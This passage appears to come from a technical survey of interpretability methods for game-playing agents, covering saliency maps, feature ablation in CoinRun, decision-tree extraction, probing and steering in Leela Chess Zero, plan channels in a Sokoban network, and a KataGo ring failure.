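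In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. Saliency maps often mark the tunnel, which seems to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at it. If aiming explained the marking, the map should mark the tunnel wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the marking became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern. The marking therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's location, which undermines the map as evidence of aiming. The experiment doesn't rule out aiming, because it measured saliency and not where the ball went.

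Amidar is a maze game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. In the agent's saliency maps, the score display was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the display to 0 at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. All four interventions changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The maps therefore couldn't predict how badly an intervention would hurt the agent, but they did draw attention to a real fault, because the agent's play depended on a display that should have been irrelevant.

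The third claim, that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies, was based on how enemies appeared more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation stayed between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern they had seen by eye was largely illusory.

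Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Three claims about agents trained with one algorithm can't show how often such explanations are wrong, but the Amidar case supports both parts of their conclusion.

### Newer ways to check the maps

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measure saliency throughout training instead of inspecting single pictures. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average the result over 50 screens. They compute saliency mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons of the previous layer and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels, keeping the total the same.

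Large or brightly colored objects can receive more saliency regardless of what the network has learned. Beylier and colleagues control for this by using the same screens throughout training, so any change in an object's share of the saliency must come from the network's weights. They also repeat their main results with other saliency methods and test the agents' behavior, for instance by changing the brick colors in Breakout. They find differences between training algorithms and, in a simulated human body, overfitting to redundant senses. They acknowledge that the measurements alone can't show whether a policy uses the objects it appears to attend to.

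More basically, nobody knows the true reason for a trained network's action, so there is no correct map to compare a heat map with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, address this by rebuilding the Atari console so that gradient methods can run on it. Their versions reproduce the memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they support. A researcher can use a saliency method to identify which part of memory controls a pixel, then check the result against the known program.

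So far they have published only a qualitative demonstration, which traces how the joystick affects the screen. The console also has no useful gradients, so they substitute smooth approximations, which could themselves cause a method to fail. Even a method that passed might give a wrong explanation of a trained network, because they know how the console works but not how the agent does.

### Finding and removing features in CoinRun

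Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied features inside a network instead of pixels. Their CoinRun agent, trained for about 2 billion steps, failed about one level in 200. It saw one image at a time and had no memory.

They studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers and calculated how much each activation there contributed to the value estimate, the expected chance of finishing the level. If $a$ stands for the layer's activations and $F$ for the part of the network that turns them into the value estimate, the contributions are

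$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each activation by its own average slope. This method, integrated gradients, follows the slope all the way from zero to the actual activation. In the earlier example with a brightness of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the contribution that the plain gradient missed. The contributions always add up to $F(a) - F(0)$.

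The researchers then combined the activations into a few features and labeled each one by looking at the images that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and others to enemies moving left. With these labels, they could follow the agent through levels it had failed. In one level, a moving enemy briefly covered a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent moved too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid hitting it. In another level, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

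The researchers also found false detections. The network detected a curved shape in the background as a coin, which raised its value estimate from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. Another time, it detected the crouching agent as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent. Neither error affected the agent's behavior. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so it isn't clear what share of failures the method can explain.

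Editing the network provided a much stronger test. If a direction $v$ in the activations represents buzzsaws, an agent without it should run into buzzsaws but otherwise play normally. Hilton and colleagues changed the next layer's weights so that it effectively received

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

at each position on the screen, which removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause, in tests of 10,000 levels.

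| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Atrey and colleagues had found few explanations that came with a test like this, which would probably have given a different result if the explanation were wrong.

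The last row of the table shows that the explanation was still incomplete. If the edit had blinded the agent completely, failures at buzzsaws should have risen to about 32 percent, but they rose only about 39 percent of the way. Further edits got at most about halfway to blinding the agent completely without harming its other abilities. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the researchers hadn't found.

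Coins pose a similar problem because, as Hilton and colleagues point out, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Even a clear positive contribution from the coin wouldn't show that the agent pursues coins, because the value estimate doesn't choose the moves. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the part that estimated value and the part that chose moves had learned different goals. Hilton and colleagues didn't test their agent with the coin moved away from the end of the level.

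The features were also much harder to interpret in agents trained on fewer levels. Two researchers judged on average 20 percent of the features interpretable after training on 100 levels, compared with 84 percent after training on 100,000. These judgments were subjective, and for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53 percent of the features interpretable and the other 9 percent. If the trend is real, it would make hidden failures harder to find, because the agents trained on 100 levels also did worst on new levels, finishing only 62 to 64 percent of them.

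### Decision trees that copy a network

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is more than 10 pixels to the left of the paddle. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for turning a trained network into such a tree. The network first plays some games, and the program trains a tree to predict the network's actions. The tree then plays, and the program records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches. The program adds these examples to the data, trains a new tree and repeats the process, so the tree also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

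VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive:

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the return the network expects from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it expects if it takes action $a$ first. A state has a weight of 1 if its best and worst actions lead to returns of 20 and 19, and a weight of 15 if they lead to 20 and 5. The tree can then use most of its questions on states where a bad action would lower the return most. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions) to get a perfect score in Atari Pong, while an earlier method without these weights needed 7,967.

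The trees are small enough to prove things about. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player only has to keep the ball in play. Both the network and a tree of 31 nodes got a perfect score in 50 test games, but that result is still compatible with a loss rate of about 6 percent. The researchers therefore wrote the rules of the game and the tree as a set of inequalities, and used a solver to search for any permitted starting state from which the tree would lose.

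The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers repaired the tree by adding a question at the top that selects a safer action in this situation. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses from any of the permitted starting states, which test games could not have established. Each check took less than five seconds.

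But the original network didn't have this fault. The tree acquired it while copying the network, and Bastani and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the network has other faults. The proof is valuable if the tree replaces the network, but it shows almost nothing about the network itself.

A readable copy of a network can also hide the network's faults. The Atari Pong tree received the position and velocity of the ball and four numbers describing the player's own paddle, but nothing about the opponent's. If the network had been following the opponent's paddle, the tree could have produced nearly the same moves from the height of the ball, because the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height. A person reading the tree would then have seen a sensible policy. The study didn't test the network for this shortcut, which Delfosse and colleagues reported six years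 later.

Large trees are also hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can trace the rules behind any single action of a deep tree but can't follow the whole tree in their head. A Pong tree with 127 nodes already scores 20 out of 21, so most of the nodes in the 769-node tree serve to win the last point. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER doesn't always find the best balance between size and performance. Policies for continuous movement are even harder to understand as trees. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simulated running animal had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

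### Policies built from named objects

SCoBots avoid some of this mismatch because the network and the tree that copies it use the same readable inputs. One component lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. Fixed functions then calculate relations between objects, such as vertical distance. A small network learns to play from these numbers alone, and VIPER turns it into a tree.

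A person can delete any object, property or relation before training, and can use the named relations to write new rewards. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle in Pong this way. In Kangaroo, a reward for moving toward the joey led the agent to finish the level instead of staying at the bottom to punch monkeys. In Skiing, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags, their first extra reward produced an agent that stopped between the flags. They had to add a reward for speed, a correction that the readable concepts made easy.

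The table gives average scores for some of the study's nine games. The guided agents had concepts removed and, in some games, received extra rewards.

| Game | SCoBots without guidance | Guided SCoBots | PPO from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
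| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |

Making the policies readable therefore reduced performance only slightly in most of these games, although the guided agents did noticeably worse in Boxing. The comparison may be too favorable to SCoBots in other games. Pixel-based PPO scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo under an older test setup, for which the study reports no SCoBots scores.

The scores don't reflect the effort of defining the objects. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the console's memory, which is almost error-free but impossible for a robot that relies on a camera. To imitate a worse detector, they left out objects 5 percent of the time and added errors of a few pixels to the positions. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but they ran this test on the networks, not the trees. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*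 (2024) describes SCoBots that use an object detector trained without labeled examples.

Someone also has to choose useful relations. Without them, the tree-based agents did worse in six of the nine games. A network can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold needs many comparisons to approximate it. A list of objects is also a poor description of a maze, so Ms. Pac-Man would need a different set of concepts.

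Another design adds outputs that answer questions about the game. Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, trained networks in small grid worlds to identify which cells an agent could reach in a given number of steps. A network trained only on these questions earned a return of 0.31, and its answers had an overlap of 0.99 with the correct set of cells. One trained only to act earned 0.89, with an overlap of 0.72, and one trained on both earned 0.82, with an overlap of 0.97. The first network had no practice at earning rewards, so its low return isn't surprising. Still, as with the board probe in the chess networks, correct answers about a game don't explain an agent's moves.

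## Tracing the computation inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a network produce its behavior. Researchers form a hypothesis about what a computation does, change the computation, and check whether the behavior changes as predicted. Removing the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent was one such test. This work can reveal an unnoticed fault, explain a known one, or point to a repair, but success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

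### The main tools

Suppose White can win a chess game by giving up the queen on h7. Black's king has to take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h3. A chess network that plays without tree search gives the queen move a probability of 60 percent. It may have computed the checkmate, or it may rate any check near the king highly.

A researcher can train a probe, or simple classifier, to look for the rook move in the network's activations by scoring pairs of squares:

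$$s(a,b) = h_a^{\top} W h_b$$

Here $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the activations at squares $a$ and $b$, and $W$ is a table of weights the researcher trains. With $a$ set to h7, where the first move lands, the probe should score h3 highest. If it does this much more reliably than a probe trained on a network with random weights, the trained network's activations contain information about the later move. The network may still not use that information, as with the board probe in Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks.

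Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the network on the puzzle and on a second position with an extra black bishop that guards h3, which spoils the checkmate. Then the researcher reruns the puzzle, but overwrites the activations at h3 with those from the second position. If the queen move becomes less likely, the choice depended on what the network had stored at h3. The usual measure is the drop in log-odds,

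$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the move's probabilities before and after patching. A fall from 60 to 20 percent gives a drop of about 1.8, and so does a fall from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, which makes likely and unlikely moves comparable. In a related test, ablation, the researcher sets part of the network to zero instead of replacing it.

The logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped early. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts it to Leela Chess Zero's network. To read out layer 9, for example, the method sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeps the rescaling steps in between, and passes the result to the policy head. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two moves, the early layers favored captures, layer 9 favored checks, layer 12 favored a quiet rook move, and only the final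 output favored the winning knight sacrifice.

Steering changes the activations in a chosen direction while the agent plays. Suppose a network that moves a mouse through a maze has a channel, a grid of activations laid over the maze, that is high only at the cheese. If a researcher lowers the value there and raises it in another cell, the mouse should go to that cell. Mini and colleagues (2023) steered a trained maze network toward new targets by changing values inside it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Steering doesn't repair the agent, though. To steer a mouse that always goes to the corner to the cheese instead, someone would have to enter the cheese's position in every maze.

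### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and parts called attention heads copy information between squares. The network can play without tree search by taking the move its policy head rates highest.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network considers later moves when it plays alone. They used puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without thinking ahead, and kept only those that the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria and obtained 23,601 positions.

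According to Sandmann and colleagues, the earlier study found three kinds of evidence. Patching the square where the player's second move would land (h3 in the example) had a much larger effect than patching most other squares. Certain attention heads carried information from that square to the square where the first move lands, and cutting this single connection made the correct move much less likely. Probes could also read the later move from the activations, with up to 90 percent accuracy when Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test.

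These tests support each other, since the probe shows that the information is present and the two interventions show that it matters. The tests cover only a few moves in positions with one clear line, so they don't show that the network searches through many alternatives as a chess program does. Jenner and colleagues studied only successes, so their work didn't find, explain or repair a failure, but it gave later researchers an account of correct play to compare with failures.

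### Correct moves that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to turn each layer of Leela's network into a separate chess player. In a tournament, the player that read out the input had an Elo rating of 351. The rating reached 993 at layer 5 and had risen only to 1,082 by layer 10. It then climbed to 1,670 at layer 13, and the complete network reached 2,268. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.)

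In other puzzles, an intermediate layer rated the winning move highest, but the complete network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for hard puzzles. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves in the winning line more than 50 percent probability once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could finish the combination if the first move was made for it.

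The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of these positions, and nearly half of the lines ended in checkmate. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, but in 68.3 percent of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head rated higher. A gray-box tester could therefore have flagged most of these positions without looking at any intermediate layer, although the same mismatch may also occur in positions that the network plays well.

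Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the intermediate layers had found the moves by luck. Luck was a possible explanation because fifteen layers with different habits produce many guesses, and a layer that favors captures and checks will pick the right move in many sacrifice puzzles without calculating anything. Patching gave the same pattern as before with somewhat smaller effects, and probes predicted the later move with up to 79 percent accuracy. One attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. In 61.6 percent of the puzzles, cutting the one connection that links the two moves had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. In one checkmate puzzle, cutting that connection lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent.

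This is strong evidence that look-ahead was active in many forgotten puzzles, but weaker evidence that it produced the correct answer in each of them. Among puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked highest at layer 13, cutting the connection displaced that move from first place in 29.9 percent of cases. In the rest, other connections or simpler cues were enough to keep it there.

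### Steering against safe play

To find out what overrides the correct move, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of play each layer favors. They took concepts such as king safety from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program. For a concept $c$, a layer's preference is

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr)$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability the layer gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move from position $s$. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives them 70 and 30 percent has a preference of 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. A layer that gives them 20 and 80 percent has a preference of +8. In Leela's network, the late layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

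The researchers then steered against this shift. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate which direction in the activations makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. With this change, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the layer, concept and strength on a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, where the network solved 519 more puzzles with steering but failed 129 it had solved before, raising the share solved from 88.6 to 92.5 percent. Steering in random directions helped far less.

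Sandmann and colleagues tested whether steering works simply by making the network favor checks and captures. They measured how well each Stockfish concept identifies checks, captures, sacrifices and quiet moves, and found that this explains only part of the effect of steering with that concept. Steering with the opponent's threats worked much better than that concept's link to those move types would predict. When they steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer, which supports the idea that steering weakens a late override.

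But the steered network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The network had no correct answer to recover in those cases, so steering must do more than keep it from overriding one. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so solving more of them doesn't show that the steered network would play ordinary games better.

Removing the last layer would also be a poor repair, because that layer adds about 600 points to the network's rating. Sandmann and colleagues describe the preference for safe play as sensible in ordinary positions and harmful in rare tactical ones. Training gives these tactical positions little weight, for the same reason that a platform agent can ignore ladders.

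The training objective didn't cause these failures. Leela's policy head learns from search visits, as AlphaZero's does. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, they would have trained the network toward the correct moves.

Tree search corrects most of the fault in normal play. The table shows how often Leela played the correct first move with different search budgets, measured in nodes (roughly, positions examined). In the columns for layer 13, the search takes its move probabilities from that layer but keeps the full network's value estimates.

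| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles, full network | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 | Solved puzzles, full network | Solved puzzles, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

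Search works here because the policy head still gives the correct move a typical probability of 16 percent, so the search soon tries it, and the value head then gives it a high value. KataGo's value head, by contrast, evaluates the rings themselves incorrectly.

Testing Leela's network without search is enough to show that it chooses the wrong move in these puzzles, but finding that an earlier layer had the right one requires looking inside the network. Sandmann and colleagues therefore discovered a cause of visible mistakes, and partly explained and repaired them. They don't know how the network implements its preference for safety, and Stockfish's concepts are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on just one.

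### How a Sokoban network stores a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The best-studied network for this game, DRC(3,3), has three layers that it runs three times before every move, and it carries its activations over to the next move. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels of 10 by 10 squares, with no built-in search and no instruction to plan.

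Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes that read the agent's future moves from this network, and suggested that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan is readable without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the level. In some of them, a high value on a square means the network plans to push a box to the right when the box reaches that square. Other channels represent pushes in the remaining directions or the player's steps.

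Taufeeque and colleagues call 59 of the 96 channels path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers could also change the agent's next action by writing into the path channels. For the channels that describe the player's own steps, this worked 53.2 percent of the time, while changing the activations along the directions found by earlier probes worked 20.7 percent of the time. They think the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan.

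The network builds its plan one square at a time. It first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, or less strongly around a corner, until a path from a box meets a path from a target. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another path can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

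### Why plans fade on large levels

Earlier work had shown that this network can solve levels larger than those in training but fails on some simple ones. It solves a zigzag corridor on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares but fails on larger ones. It solves another level, which requires backing out of a dead end, at 20 by 20 squares but not at 30 by 30.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced these failures to a fading signal. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each step along the path keeps a share $r$ of the previous square's activation, so after $k$ squares the signal has strength

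$$a_k = r^k a_0$$

With $r = 0.8$, 11 percent of the signal remains after 10 squares and 3.5 percent after 15. This may be enough on a training level, where boxes and targets are never far apart. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises $r$ to 0.96, so 29 percent remains after 30 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 instead gives $r = 1.12$, and both the signal and any stray activation grow about 30-fold over 30 squares.

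The real network behaved in much the same way. Multiplying the weights that update its stored activations by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares and the dead-end level at 40 by 40. On much larger levels, the plan still faded. The paper gives the factor that solved the 40 by 40 level as 1.4 in its main text but 1.2 in its appendix, where the network gets stuck in a loop at 1.4 and its activations change chaotically.

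This explanation of a known failure is convincing because it led to a repair that works without retraining. The repair has limits other than level size. The network's output stage accepts only 10 by 10 grids, so on larger levels the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads the next action, which makes the repaired agent somewhat different from the original. Multiplying all the weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well.

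The same explanation predicted a fault that nobody had seen. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer short paths, but the path channels don't record length. The network normally chooses the shorter path because it connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long path was three squares from the target and the short one was still two, it chose the short one.

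They take this as evidence that the network pursues something slightly different from its training reward. The difference is harmless here. The experiment also depends on planting half-finished plans, which may never occur in normal play. Still, this is a rare case where researchers understood a mechanism well enough to predict a wrong choice before observing it.

The explanation covers only part of the network and doesn't account for when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also make the network choose a worse plan for no apparent reason. Other failures could be hidden in this unexplained behavior.

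### Language models trained on tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (October 2026) applied similar tools to language models in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can calculate every best move.

The trained models chose a best move in 27 to 76 percent of positions, compared with 0.4 to 8.0 percent for untrained models that had to answer in the same format. This gap overstates how much strategy the trained models learned. Many positions have several equally good moves, and even in positions with five or more available moves, choosing a legal move at random would find a best move 39.2 percent of the time. The best model found one in 63.6 percent of those positions. The untrained models did much worse than random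 legal play, so part of the improvement probably comes from learning to give legal answers.

Ordinary tests revealed clear weaknesses. The best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 percent when the board was drawn in text characters instead of described in words. The model chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of the same board only just over half the time, whether or not it had trained on any version of that board.

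Nagar and Tan used probes to find out what training had changed inside the models. Even before training, probes could identify with perfect accuracy whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were less accurate on strategic facts, such as whether the player had to block, and training didn't improve this. Training did change how strongly each fact shaped the activations in the middle layers, where the stage of the game became much more prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to better use information already in the prompt and did not develop new strategic concepts.

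However, the prominent patterns in the middle layers may have little to do with how the model chooses its move. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and patched the activations from one board into a run on the other. When they patched layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the first board's best move in 66 cases. It chose that move in 10 cases without patching and in 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, and steering along the "whose turn" direction in the middle layers didn't change the output.

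The study measured activations only at the last word of the prompt, so it could have missed strategic reasoning while the model writes its answer. It also tested only for concepts that the researchers had defined or discovered by grouping similar boards. The study partly explains known weaknesses but doesn't repair them. In a result that applies more widely, probes could tell impossible boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models answered as though the impossible boards were normal. A monitor that reads activations could have flagged these boards even though the models' answers showed no sign of a problem.

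### The labor behind an explanation

All of these networks are small compared with leading language models, and explaining them took a lot of human work. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of them. They used an automatic method to find similar structures in four more networks with different random seeds, but the method only partly reproduced their hand-made labels. Computing power was less of an obstacle, since Sandmann and colleagues report that their main experiments take two or three days on one workstation with two graphics cards.

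The studies also relied on knowing what correct play looks like. Chess puzzles come with solutions, a Sokoban level is either solved or not, and a program can solve tic-tac-toe completely. Without such answers, Sandmann and colleagues would still have seen the network's preferred move change from layer to layer, as it does in most positions, but they couldn't have told whether a change was harmful or useful.

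In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are enough to catch the important failures that behavioral tests miss. They also urge caution about what to conclude from finding information in a network, and the game studies support that caution.

### A first look inside KataGo

To find out why KataGo misjudged rings, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone. In one position the stones formed a closed ring, and in the other the changed stone broke it. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differed strongly. These channels showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken in both positions, so they seem to respond to the ring rather than to any changed stone.

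The same channels also stood out in a comparison with a later version of the network, which KataGo's developers had trained on ring positions. On a ring, the later version's activations in these channels differed from the original's in much the same way as breaking the ring had changed the original's. This links the channels to the fault more closely than the first comparison alone does.

This doesn't show that the channels cause the failure. Across a larger set of networks, those with the extra training began to differ sharply from the others at around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may only be where the problem is most visible. They suggest these channels as a place to intervene. A natural next test would be to copy the channels' activations from the position with the broken ring into the one with the closed ring. If KataGo then recognized the danger, the channels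 would be part of the mechanism.

The leading hypothesis is still that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, as KataGo's developer suggested. If so, the network's estimate of the number of liberties should keep rising from layer to layer in a closed ring but level off in an open chain, which a probe could measure. A complete account would also have to explain why KataGo makes the mistake even though it receives liberty counts from a separate, hand-written algorithm.

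KataGo's developers have repaired other weaknesses without such an account. Go programs often misread ladders, long chases across the board in which each move is practically forced. The developers solved this problem by writing an ordinary program that works out ladders and feeds the result to the network. They could do this because they knew about ladders and could write down a rule for them.
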